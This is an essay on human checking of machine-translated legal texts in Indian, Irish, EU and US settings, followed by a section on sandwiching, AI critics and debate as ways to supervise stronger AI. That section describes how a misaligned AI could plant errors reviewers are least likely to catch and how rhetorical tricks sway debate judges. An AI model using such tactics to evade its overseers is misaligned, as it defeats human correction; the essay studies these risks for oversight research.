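An institution can guard against such mistakes by having someone who knows both languages check a machine translation before anyone acts on it. The Allahabad High Court, the highest court of the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh, has set up this kind of check on a large scale. Its judges write mostly in English, but most people in the state speak Hindi. According to LiveLaw's *Allahabad High Court Makes 1 Lakh Judgments Available In Hindi* (2026), the number of judgments available free in Hindi on the court's website reached 100,000 (one lakh) in October 2026.

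### Who checks the Hindi judgments

In September 2024, the collection contained 8,338 of the court's judgments, according to a written reply in the Rajya Sabha (2024), the upper house of India's parliament. By May 2026 it had more than 82,000, according to LiveLaw's *Allahabad High Court Publishes Hindi Translations Of 'Cawnpore Bomb Blast Case'* (2026). Between those dates, the court added roughly 125 judgments a day, weekends included. It used to translate mainly the judgments that its judges approve for publication in the law reports. Since March 2026, it has also translated all other final judgments of three pages or more, according to LawChakra's *Major Legal Reform*.

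The Allahabad High Court (2023) invited advocates who practise there to correct software-generated translations of its reportable judgments. Each of these checkers, whom the court calls "vetters", had to certify that the translation was correct and sign every page. A new call (Allahabad High Court, 2026) is also open to retired judicial officers and to law graduates who don't practise.

Applicants need no qualification in translation, but they have to pass a test that involves translating one civil and one criminal judgment. Choosing lawyers is defensible, because the law graduates in Prieto Ramos and Guzmán's revision study corrected nearly as many errors as the legal translation specialists. The test is a weaker safeguard, because the court sends it by email and an applicant could do much of it with translation software. Testing applicants with Arthern's method of planting errors in a text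 would be closer to the job.

The 2023 notice includes a sample of the machine's raw Hindi, from a passage about a Supreme Court decision. The software put a full stop in the middle of a case number, apparently because the English had the abbreviation "No(s)." It also mistranslated "decided on 27.09.2021", so that in the Hindi the case makes the decision. A Hindi speaker would notice that something was wrong with both sentences without looking at the English. Today's software would probably avoid these errors, leaving vetters to find ones that are harder to notice.

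The court does not appear to have published the size of its panel of vetters or how many of the 100,000 translations they have checked. The 2026 notice sets no time limit and no standard for how many errors a vetter may miss. The court can remove vetters for poor performance, but the notice includes no method for measuring performance. According to IANS's *Over 42,500 Supreme Court judgments translated into regional languages using AI*, India's law minister told parliament in December 2024 that committees of the High Courts monitor the translation work. This monitoring could range from rereading samples to counting uploads.

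### How much work a full check would take

The High Court of Andhra Pradesh, a state in south-east India where most people speak Telugu, does publish staffing figures in its *Annual Report 2025*. The report describes translation "with the help of AI tools" and the services of advocates.

| | Supreme Court judgments | High Court judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Translators | 23 | 13 |
| Judgments assigned | 2,997 | 1,659 |
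| Judgments uploaded | 1,875 (63%) | 1,066 (64%) |
| Uploaded per translator | 82 | 82 |
| Rupees paid | 589,100 | 1,141,500 |
| Rupees per uploaded judgment | 314 | 1,071 |

The report gives neither the hours worked nor the length of the texts, so these figures don't show how long anyone spent on a judgment. The payments are also hard to interpret. At Allahabad's rate of one rupee per English word, 314 rupees would cover less than a page, so the court either pays less for Supreme Court judgments or had not yet paid for all of them.

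If each translator in Allahabad had translated 82 judgments, the court would have needed about 1,200 translators to reach 100,000. Allahabad must therefore have a far larger panel than Andhra Pradesh, get far more work from each translator, or publish many translations with little or no checking.

If the average judgment has 2,000 English words, adding 125 judgments a day, seven days a week, means checking about 350,000 words each working day. At 5,000 words a day each, the court would need a panel of roughly 70 full-time vetters. At about 2,500 words a day, the pace of the experienced specialists in Prieto Ramos and Guzmán's study, it would need 140. Advocates with their own clients would presumably vet part-time, so the panel would have to be larger still.

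The court pays vetters one rupee for each word of the English judgment, the same rate in 2026 as in 2023. A vetter who checks 10,000 words in a day therefore earns four times as much as one who checks 2,500, regardless of how many errors each finds. Künzli worried that paying revisers by the amount of text would lead them to stop comparing the translation with the source, and the vetters have the same incentive. Signing every page may discourage them from skimming, as long as somebody occasionally checks what they signed.

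### When the English version prevails

Errors in the Hindi judgments do not change anybody's legal rights. The 2023 notice requires a disclaimer on every page of the translation, and Narayanan, in *Allahabad High Court Launches Online Portal To Access Hindi Translations*, describes the texts as for personal information and not for official purposes. According to Bar and Bench, the Delhi High Court's Hindi translations are likewise meant only to help litigants understand a judgment, and the English version "shall be authentic" for all official purposes.

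This limits the damage but doesn't remove it. Suppose a court dismisses a claim "with liberty to file afresh", meaning that the claimant may start again, and the Hindi translation leaves out those words. The claimant still has the right to sue but might not use it, because the translation suggests that the case is over. They can't read the original, so a disclaimer telling them to rely on it is of little help.

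The best-known error in India is a mistranslation of "leave granted", the phrase with which the Supreme Court agrees to hear a full appeal. In Bar and Bench's *‘Leave granted’ became ‘Chutti swikriti’* (2026), Justice K.V. Viswanathan recalls that AI translated the phrase in his first Supreme Court judgment as if somebody's holiday had been approved. Dhumale (2024), in *Supreme Court Highlights Errors Of Artificial Intelligence*, quotes him already telling the story in August 2024, when Justice B.R. Gavai added that he had seen another version with much the same meaning. Because the error is that old, it is weak evidence about current software. It is also no evidence about human checking, because it is unclear whether a vetter had seen the translation.

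Errors like this reach the newspapers because they are funny. A Hindi sentence that gives the wrong party thirty days to appeal would be much less likely to come up in a judge's speech, because it might go unnoticed.

Human translators also have a poor record in the Supreme Court. *Supreme Court Flags 'Horrendous' Translations, Says AoRs Must Act Responsibly* (Bakshi, 2025) reports that in March 2025 the judges complained about mistranslated documents and asked who should be responsible for them. *Supreme Court expresses dissatisfaction over translation of trial court judgement* (Daksha Legal, 2025) reproduces an October 2025 order in which the court recorded its dissatisfaction with the English translation of a trial judgment and wrote, "Each word, every comma has an impact." Neither report attributes the errors to machine translation. Anyone who compares AI translation with a careful professional's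 work may be comparing it with a quality of translation the courts don't usually get.

### Ireland and the cost of translation

In Ireland, machine translation would replace work that the courts already pay people to do. Murphy (2026) reports in *Courts Service considers implementing AI translators in bid to save money* that the Courts Service spends about €4 million a year on translation and interpreting. Some of that money pays for interpreters at hearings, whose work can't simply be taken over by software that translates documents.

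The saving would depend heavily on how much human checking is done. Suppose the Courts Service pays €1 million a year for written translations, and post-editing costs 60% as much as translating from scratch. Post-editing everything would save €400,000. Publishing the raw output would save nearly the whole million, so an office that adopts AI to cut costs can cut them further by reducing the checking.

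Some of these translations are also a legal right. A 2010 EU directive on interpretation and translation in criminal proceedings, which binds Ireland, entitles suspects who don't understand the language of the case to a written translation of essential documents, including the charge and any judgment. The translation must be good enough to safeguard the fairness of the proceedings, but the directive does not require a second person to check it. A suspect who receives a faulty translation of a charge is worse off than under the old system, whereas most readers of the Hindi judgments previously had no translation.

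### Errors in EU laws

The European Union publishes its laws in 24 languages, and each version is equally authentic. An error in one version is therefore an error in the law itself, so the EU can't use India's disclaimer for its laws. When the versions conflict, the Court of Justice of the European Union compares them and considers the purpose of the provision.

An early example is *Stauder* (1969), a case about cheap butter for people on welfare. The German version of the Commission's decision required them to show the shop a coupon in their own name. Other versions required only a coupon that referred to the person in some way, such as by a number. The difference came to light only because a recipient in the German city of Ulm objected to revealing his name and went to court. The court chose the less burdensome reading.

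EU institutions correct many errors without a court case by publishing a notice called a corrigendum. Under one provision in the English version of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, organisations had to appoint a data protection officer if they processed sensitive data "and" data on criminal convictions on a large scale. Read literally, this provision did not cover a hospital with millions of health records but no data on convictions. The EU changed "and" to "or" in May 2018, two years after adopting the law and two days before it began to apply.

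One word had changed who had a duty in one of the most closely read laws in Europe, and the institutions' lawyers and linguists had missed it. In his 2009 article *Corrigenda in the Official Journal of the European Union*, Michal Bobek objects that some corrigenda change the substance of a law, even though people may already have relied on the earlier text.

Corrigenda prove that serious errors escape professional review, but they can't measure how often, because they omit errors that revisers caught before publication and errors that nobody has found yet. Institutions also leave some known errors uncorrected because they are too minor or because a court can resolve them through interpretation.

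A text with more corrigenda doesn't necessarily contain more errors. Thousands of lawyers read the GDPR, so somebody was likely to notice the "and". A similar error in a regulation on animal feed labelling, which fewer people read, may last for decades. A language version may have many corrigenda because its translators were careless or because its readers are unusually attentive. The counts also include drafting errors as well as translation errors, and the GDPR error was probably a drafting error, since English was the main working language. A corrigendum doesn't record whether a machine supplied the faulty wording, so we can't tell from the counts whether machine translation has made EU laws better or worse.

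### What the law requires of reviewers

Several laws and draft laws now require a person to check or supervise AI output. They are more specific about who that person should be than about how well the check must work.

| Rules | Who reviews | Skill required | Standard for the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allahabad High Court | Retired judicial officers, advocates and law graduates | Passing a test on two judgments | No correction rate or minimum time |
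| Supreme Court of India's *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026* (2026), a draft | Officers whom the court nominates | None specific to translation | No correction rate or minimum time; yearly audit of the AI system |
| US health-care rule | A qualified human translator | Proficiency in both languages and any specialised vocabulary | No correction rate, minimum time or routine audit |
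| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | People whom the organisation using the system assigns | Competence, training and authority | No correction rate or minimum time |

#### United States

The US rule, 45 CFR 92.201, is the clearest of the four. The Department of Health and Human Services issued it in 2024 for hospitals, insurers and other health organisations that receive federal money. If they use machine translation, a qualified human translator must review the result if the text is critical to a patient's rights, benefits or access to care, if accuracy is essential, or if the source contains complex, non-literal or technical language. Discharge instructions, for example, would easily meet at least one of these conditions.

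Under the rule, a qualified translator must have shown that they can read and write both languages and must be able to translate accurately, without changing, omitting or adding anything. The physicians in Mehandru and colleagues' experiment would not qualify, even with a back-translation, because they knew no Chinese. The rule doesn't define a review, so a translator who skims forty discharge letters in an hour has arguably reviewed them. If the translator misses a wrong dose, the hospital may learn of it only when a patient falls ill.

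For other public services, the US government has moved towards offering less translation. In March 2025, President Trump made English the official language and revoked a 2000 order that had required federal agencies to improve access for people with limited English. In guidance issued that July, the Attorney General told agencies to reduce non-essential multilingual services and recommended responsible use of AI and machine translation as a cheaper way to overcome language barriers. This guidance does not replace the health-care rule, which is a binding regulation. But an agency that cuts its translation staff will have fewer people able to check the software's translations.

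#### European Union

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk AI system be able to understand its limits, override it and stay aware of automation bias, which the Act names. Awareness is a modest requirement, because the translation experiments provide no evidence that reviewers who know about anchoring are immune to it. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027.

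These rules will rarely apply to translation, whenever they take effect. AI that helps a judge interpret facts and law, or helps officials examine asylum applications, normally counts as high-risk. But the Act exempts systems that only perform a preparatory task, and its recitals, the explanatory notes at the start, give "translation of initial documents" as an example. The reason given there is that such a task has very little effect on the assessment that follows.

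That reasoning works only if the official can read the original or has a reliable translation by the time they decide. In the British case of AA, which the EU rules do not cover, the tribunal had little besides the machine translation. If an asylum officer disbelieves an applicant because of a mistranslated word, no later step would naturally reveal the error.

The Act requires a stronger check for certain systems that identify people by their faces or other biometric data. At least two competent people generally have to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. Nothing similar applies to a translated confession or witness statement.

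#### India

India's rules for AI in courts were still a draft in late November 2026, according to the Hindi newspaper Jagran (2026). The text published by the Supreme Court of India would let courts use AI to translate judgments and case papers, provided that a person verifies the translation's "accuracy and fidelity to the original". That wording implies that the person must compare the translation with the original, which the American rule does not explicitly require. The draft requires a designated officer to certify that automated transcripts of hearings are accurate, but it has no such requirement for translations.

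Another clause could weaken the check considerably. The officer responsible for an AI tool may skip verification if they record their reasons in writing. Tools used only for administrative work need no individual verification once the court's AI office has certified them as reliable. The draft defines administrative work as everything a court does other than decide cases. Publishing a Hindi version of a finished judgment could therefore count as administrative, although the translation clause seems to require a check every time.

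The draft answers the Supreme Court's question about who is responsible for a bad translation, at least when AI produced it. Whoever files an inaccurate AI-generated document would be fully responsible for it and couldn't blame the software. Courts would also have to keep a database of AI incidents, including erroneous output that creates a substantial risk of harm. Like corrigenda, the database would contain only errors that someone noticed.

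The yearly audits could fill this gap, but the draft requires courts to audit the AI systems, not the people who check them. A court could cheaply do both. If it took 300 published translations at random, had experts compare them with the English, and found no critical errors, it could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of its translations contain one, since

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

This limit assumes that the experts miss nothing. If they catch only 70% of faulty translations, it rises to about 1.4%. The sample would cost 600,000 rupees, or under $7,000, at 2,000 words per judgment and one rupee per word. Even at several times Allahabad's usual rate, that would be a small price for knowing how reliable 100,000 translated judgments are.

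Courts have set accuracy targets before, but for the translation software rather than the people who check it. According to ThePrint's *Supreme Court will now translate daily orders and judgments into 9 languages*, officials tested an early system, aiming for at least 90% accuracy. If that meant 90% of sentences, a 100-sentence judgment could still contain ten wrong ones, and a vetter who corrected 85% of them would leave one or two.

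### The case for translating anyway

The strongest argument for these projects is that most of the texts would never be translated into the reader's language without machine translation. At 2,000 words each, the 100,000 judgments contain 200 million words. If a translator working from scratch manages 2,500 words a day, the work would take about 350 people a full year. Courts with long backlogs are unlikely to pay for that, and they never did before machine translation was available.

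India's government told Parliament that translating judgments is part of the access to justice envisaged by the constitution. People have to obey the law whether or not they can read it, and a litigant who can't read the judgment in their own case depends on a summary from a lawyer, who may be busy, expensive or keen to hide a mistake. With a Hindi version, the litigant can at least ask why the judge rejected a particular document. The Press Information Bureau's *From Digitisation to Intelligence* (2026) makes a related argument that AI can help Indian courts cope with rising caseloads and many languages.

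Strict checking can also deprive people of translations. In Andhra Pradesh, more than a third of the judgments assigned to translators had not yet appeared online. Checking may not explain all of the delay, but requiring a specialist to spend two hours on every judgment would lengthen the queue. A tenant facing eviction may be better off with an imperfect translation now than waiting a year for a perfect one.

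However, a wrong translation can be worse than none. Somebody who has only an English judgment knows that they don't understand it and will probably ask for help, but they may not if they read in a fluent but wrong Hindi translation that their appeal has failed. The access argument is therefore strongest for old judgments that people read to learn about the law, and weakest for documents that a particular person must act on by a certain date. It also gives little support to replacing professional translators, as Ireland might do, because people there would otherwise get a human translation.

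Courts can check some parts of a translation more closely than others. The paragraphs at the end of a judgment usually contain the order: who won, who pays, and how long they have. If the order takes up 200 of a judgment's 2,000 words, a vetter could check the orders of ten judgments in the time it takes to check one judgment in full. The vetter would sometimes need to read earlier paragraphs to understand an order, and translation errors in the judge's reasoning would remain. But the claimant whose case the court dismissed "with liberty to file afresh" would be much more likely to find out that they can try again.

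## What translation review can and cannot show about supervising stronger AI

A court that doubts its machine-translated judgments can have someone who reads both languages check a sample. If an AI system knew more about its subject than any person, nobody could check its work this way. Sandwiching lets researchers simulate that situation while experts can still find the mistakes.

### How sandwiching works

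The AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed the method in 2021. The name refers to a model whose ability lies between that of non-experts and that of experts. With a French lease, the steps would be:

1. A model translates the lease into English. It knows far more French than the lawyer who will use the translation, but it makes mistakes that a bilingual legal specialist would catch.
2. The lawyer reviews the English with some form of help, such as a second translation or another model's criticisms, but may not consult the specialists.
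3. Once the lawyer is satisfied, the specialists compare the result with the French and grade it.
4. The researchers improve the help and try again with other lawyers and leases.

The goal is help so reliable that lawyers get step 2 right the first time, without anyone grading them. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) uses the same roles for planning software and measures success by the gap between non-expert and expert supervision. If *A*₀ is the non-experts' accuracy alone, *A*₁ their accuracy with help, and *A*₂ the experts' accuracy, then

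share of the gap closed = (*A*₁ − *A*₀) / (*A*₂ − *A*₀).

If a lawyer spots 20% of the critical errors alone and 50% with help, and a specialist would spot 80%, the help has closed half the gap between the lawyer and the specialist.

### An early demonstration

In 2022, Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version that used existing answer keys instead of experts. Participants could chat with a language model but not retrain it. They answered multiple-choice exam questions from a collection called MMLU, many of which need specialist knowledge. They also answered questions about a 5,000-word story, with five minutes for each question, which was too little time to read the story properly.

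| Accuracy | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone | 57% | 59% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

The model closed a little over half the gap on the exam questions and slightly more on the reading task. Confidence also rose, from 54% to 80% on the exam questions, where it ended slightly higher than accuracy.

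The results come from only four people per task, because the researchers excluded a fifth from each for doing too well without help. Participants also saw the right answer after every question, so they could learn when to trust the model, but people supervising a superhuman AI would not get that feedback.

The gain may also have little to do with judging the model's answers. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and found that participants did worse on exam questions when they talked to the model for longer. They suggest that people often answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. Longer conversations may simply have been about harder questions, but a rough calculation supports the idea. If people know 43% of the answers and guess the rest from four options, they score

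0.43 + (0.57 × 0.25) ≈ 57%,

which matches their score without help. If they instead accept the model's answer whenever they don't know, and it is right 57% of the time, they score

0.43 + (0.57 × 0.57) ≈ 75%.

That is the score they reached with the model, and nobody had to evaluate an answer to a question they couldn't already answer. The model probably did worse on the questions people found hard, so people may have done some real evaluation as well. But a lawyer who reads no French can't use this strategy, because they can't translate any of the clauses.

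### AI critics

Recchia and colleagues chose questions that participants could hardly answer alone, about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and the invented language Lojban. In their first study, 192 people chose between two answers. They were right 55% of the time alone and 71% after chatting with a model. The model alone was right 75% of the time, so human supervision made the final answers slightly worse. Some participants also read the model's arguments for both options. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but not overall.

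The second study came closer to testing an AI critic. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions. For each one, they saw GPT-4's answer, which was right three-quarters of the time, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half of them also got a list of points to check, written by GPT-4. One question was how to say "I could do nothing but cry" in Lojban, and the list included looking up the two candidate verbs, one for weeping and one for screaming.

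The lists didn't help. Participants who had them got 73% right, compared with 74% for those who didn't. Experts thought only about 40% of the points were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction. With or without a list, participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when that answer was wrong.

Ten more people worked without any AI and also averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more. Two scored 88% and 90%, higher than any of the 106 who saw GPT-4's answers, while two others scored 50% and 58%. Seeing the same advice seems to have moved the 106 people's scores closer to the model's, much as a shared draft can lead two post-editors to leave in the same error.

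An AI critic can make human reviewers more accurate when they can verify its criticisms. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), 66 law students reviewed real debt cases in which the defendant had usually not responded. Half of the students saw an AI's verdict on each legal requirement, with quotations from the case file. Those students were correct about 94% of the time, compared with 88% for the others, and took a quarter less time. Their confidence didn't change significantly, and they caught most of the AI's mistakes.

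Much of the improvement came from students rejecting fewer valid cases. In the 11 reviews of files with the most serious defects, the students with AI help rejected nine and those without it rejected eight. The help made more difference in finding sums of money that didn't match, where students caught 17 of 18 errors with it and 11 without. The AI alone was right about 93% of the time, so the students added little to its accuracy. The students could also read the French quotations, whereas a lawyer who reads no French would have to rely on the critic for their meaning.

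### Debate

In a debate, two copies of a model argue for opposite answers and a person decides who is right. Researchers usually compare this with a single AI adviser assigned at random to argue for the right or the wrong answer. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested both on claims about COVID-19, with 68 judges who held either mainstream or sceptical views. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used unfamiliar scientific and technological topics, with 507 people across several experiments.

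| Experiment | Help | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63% | 70% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Single adviser | 61% | 60% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41% | 58% |
| Carro and colleagues | Single adviser | 51% | 49% |

In both experiments, debate raised accuracy and the single adviser didn't, though the adviser could still raise confidence. Among Rahman and colleagues' mainstream judges who started and finished with the wrong answer, confidence rose by 20 points with a single adviser and by 10 after a debate. Confidence after a debate was a useful signal in Carro and colleagues' experiments, where judges who were at least 75% confident were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges.

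The 16-point gain is less impressive than it looks. The percentages are consistent with 53 right answers out of 92, and tossing a coin for each answer would give a score at least that far above or below half about one time in six. The judges also started well below half, partly because the researchers deliberately included people with false beliefs about the topic. Anyone who answered at random the second time would have pulled the average up towards 50%.

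When Carro and colleagues combined the votes of several judges and gave more weight to confident judges, the groups' accuracy rose from 46% to 65%. Letting judges discuss the debate with each other added nothing. This suggests that a law firm with two reviewers should have them decide separately before they talk.

An adviser who argues for the wrong side half the time is also an easy baseline for oversight methods to beat. A real AI system is usually right, so trusting it works well until it makes a serious mistake. In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which an oversight method helped human judges more than a strong current model that just argued for the answer it chose.

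According to Carro and colleagues' summary of earlier work, debate did better than a single adviser when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. Without that advantage, debate didn't consistently beat judges who answered directly. A lawyer who can't read French is in a similar position to the first group of judges, because the debaters can read the lease and the lawyer can't. But the lawyer also can't understand the French that a debater quotes.

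### Why translation is a good test

Translation has several advantages over the questions in these experiments. Bilingual specialists will usually agree on whether a clause reverses a duty, and researchers can seed errors in minutes by changing "shall" to "may". *FindTheFlaws* (2025) offers similar material for other subjects. It contains solutions with and without flaws, and experts have marked the flaws.

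Reviewers also range from lawyers with no French to specialists in both legal systems. Researchers could give reviewers at each level of expertise the same help and see whether it becomes less useful as the gap between reviewer and model widens, which an experiment with only one group of non-experts can't show. A decline would be a warning about supervising AI that is further ahead of us.

Translation review is also real work. Lawyers already sign contracts that they can read only in translation, and a client can lose money or a home because of an error. Lawyers therefore have more reason to take care than online volunteers judging a trivia question, who also lack professional habits to guide them. These advantages make translation useful for finding out which forms of help fail, even if it differs from supervising a much stronger AI.

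### Accidental and strategic errors

A translation system drops a *ne* by accident, but a misaligned AI might choose the errors its supervisor is least likely to notice. Such errors could be much harder to catch. In Sarti and colleagues' highlighting experiment, for example, the unaided editors all missed the same three wrong acronyms, and an adversary who knew this would have put its errors in acronyms.

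Researchers can answer this objection by instructing a model to mislead the reviewer, for example by translating a lease in the tenant's favour with changes that the landlord's lawyer will miss. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) did something similar with debates in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. They had 369 people each read an AI debate about a detective story and decide who was guilty. In most of the debates, a model had rewritten one side's speeches to include jargon, padding, logical fallacies or repeated appeals to an early piece of information.

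These tricks moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. Only 30% of participants could tell which side had used them. Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The researchers kept only the rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges, so untested tricks would probably have had less effect, though a strategic AI might also test its tricks first.

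A translation model's errors can look strategic without any intent to deceive. If developers reward the model whenever reviewers approve its work, training discourages the errors that reviewers notice but not the ones they miss, so the remaining errors would be the hardest to catch.

A model instructed to deceive is an imperfect stand-in for one that has learned to deceive through training, because its errors may be cruder. We would therefore have good reason to worry if reviewers missed most of these errors, but only modest grounds for confidence if they caught them all.

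### Errors confined to one sentence

A reviewer can find many translation errors by comparing one sentence at a time with the original. But a flaw in a research plan or a large computer program may be noticeable only when the reviewer considers several parts together.

Legal texts also contain errors of this kind, such as the misuse of a defined term. If the French lease requires the Landlord to insure *l'Immeuble*, the whole building, "the premises" looks like a reasonable translation. A reviewer will see the problem only if they remember the definition from twenty pages earlier, which limits "the Premises" to the shop and its storeroom.

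Seeding more errors like this would make the test more realistic, but it wouldn't fully answer the objection. A specialist checking a translation has a source text that sets out, clause by clause, what the English should mean. Nobody has such a text for an AI system's research plan, so reviewing the plan is probably harder than reviewing a translation of even a complicated lease.

### Specialists who can still check the work

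A sandwiching experiment on translation can tell us something about supervising AI that nobody can check, even though specialists can check a translation. The lawyer reviewing the translation has to decide without the specialists' help. The specialists check it only at the end, so the researchers can find out whether the lawyer was right.

The researchers also use those grades to choose which forms of help to keep, which creates a harder problem. They might keep a method that happens to suit leases and current models, and nobody would notice if it stopped working with a stronger system. Success in translation is therefore weaker evidence than failure. If an AI critic can't help a lawyer find a reversed duty in a lease, we shouldn't expect it to help with a task that no specialist understands.

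The specialists who grade the translations can also miss errors. Even the best of Prieto Ramos and Guzmán's 44 revisers missed one of the 12 errors. If an error were subtle enough to get past both the reviewers and the graders, the translation would be counted as correct. Seeded errors avoid this problem if the people who plant them keep a record.

### A language that nobody can translate

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, has described a translation problem with no experts. We have plenty of texts in English and in Klingon, the language of an alien species in *Star Trek*, but nobody speaks both languages and no text exists in both. A model that learns to predict the next word in each language becomes fluent in both and presumably learns a lot about what Klingon words mean. The problem is how to train it to explain those meanings honestly in English.

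Human feedback fails because a rater who doesn't know Klingon can't tell which of two English translations is better. Debate is also difficult. If two copies of the model argue over whether *qapla* means "great success" or "minor success", each can cite phrases that contain the word. But any single phrase is weak evidence, and the copies may also disagree about the other words in it. The model may also be unable to identify which of its millions of training texts its interpretation came from.

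Back-translation could fail completely if the model always swapped the words for "landlord" and "tenant" in both directions. Every Klingon contract would come back matching the original, even though the English version gave every duty to the wrong party. Any bilingual reader would quickly notice the same error in a French lease.

Christiano suggests having a helper model explain Klingon to a person, who then tries to predict the next Klingon word. Wrong explanations should lead to worse predictions. However, the helper could also improve the predictions by hinting at the next word without explaining the text. Christiano presents the idea only as a vague hope.

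*A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2022) shows mathematically that software could translate between two languages without parallel texts, and that the error rate falls as the language becomes more complex and the two languages have more in common. The texts alone may therefore contain enough information to identify the right translation. But this doesn't give people a way to check that a particular model has found that translation, or that it outputs the translation it found.

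The same problem could arise wherever AI systems learn things that no person knows. Software can check a formal mathematical proof line by line, but it can't check a model's prediction that a business plan will make money that way. People would have to trust the prediction or wait to see whether it came true.

### A sandwiching study with French leases

A study of legal translation could be much closer to this problem than a set of exam questions, while still having a known right answer. The main participants would be 160 lawyers or senior law students who read no French. They would review English translations of French leases and decide, for each clause, whether to rely on it or refer it to a bilingual specialist. The researchers would randomly assign 40 people to each of four groups:

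- The first group gets no help.
- The second sees another English translation of each clause, from an unrelated system.
- The third has an AI critic that flags suspect clauses and explains the French word by word.
- The fourth reads a short debate in which one copy of a model attacks the translation and another defends it.

Back-translation is missing because it would give these participants French that they couldn't read.

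After an hour of training, each participant would review 240 clauses in two three-hour sessions on separate days. That leaves 90 seconds per clause, so the help has to be brief. The researchers wouldn't reveal any answers until the end. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people checked only the facts on which the model was at most 75% confident. Here, participants would also review clauses on which the model was more confident, because it might be very confident about a mistake such as "may assign".

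Twelve of the 240 clauses would contain a seeded critical error. Three would be small changes such as a dropped negation, three would be wrong legal concepts, and three would be visible only to someone who compared two clauses. A model instructed to favour one party and to get its errors past both the reviewer and the help the reviewer receives would write the remaining three. Each participant would get a random selection from a pool of about 100 errors, so that a few unusual ones couldn't decide the result. Beforehand, three specialists would separately check the other clauses, and the researchers would keep only those all three accepted.

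To test the effect of rare errors, half of each group would also see obvious, unscored errors in another 48 clauses. Errors would appear in one clause out of four for this half, and in one out of 20 for the other. Real errors may be rarer still, but at one in 200 a participant would need 60 hours to see 12. Spreading the scored errors evenly over each session would also let the researchers compare the first hour with the third.

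The main outcome would be

*J* = *H* − *F*,

where *H* is the share of seeded critical errors that a participant refers and *F* is the share of correct clauses that they refer. Somebody who refers everything scores zero, as does somebody who refers nothing. Twenty legal translation specialists would review the same material with the French, and their score would serve as the expert level for calculating how much of the gap each form of help closes.

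Suppose that participants refer 40% of the critical errors without help, and the study should be able to detect an increase to 55%. For an 80% chance of detecting it, after allowing for three comparisons with the unaided group, each group needs about

10.5 × (0.40 × 0.60 + 0.55 × 0.45) / 0.15² ≈ 227

independent chances to catch an error. One person's results are related, however. With a correlation of 0.1 and 12 errors per person, the number rises by a factor of 1 + (11 × 0.1) = 2.1, to about 477, or 40 people per group. Recruiting 180 would allow for dropouts.

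With 120 chances in each group to catch each type of error, the study could reliably detect only differences between groups of about 20 percentage points or more. If the strategic errors are the main concern, seeding more of them or recruiting more people would be worthwhile.

The researchers should also record how confident participants are in each clause they accept. Help that leaves *J* unchanged but makes people more confident in a mistranslation such as "The Tenant may assign the lease" does harm. The critic should also be scored alone, as if exactly the clauses it flags were referred. If lawyers who use the critic score no higher than it does alone, their review has added nothing. If they catch most of the dropped negations but few of the errors written to get past them, the critic may be good enough for ordinary leases but not for supervising an AI that might deceive its users.
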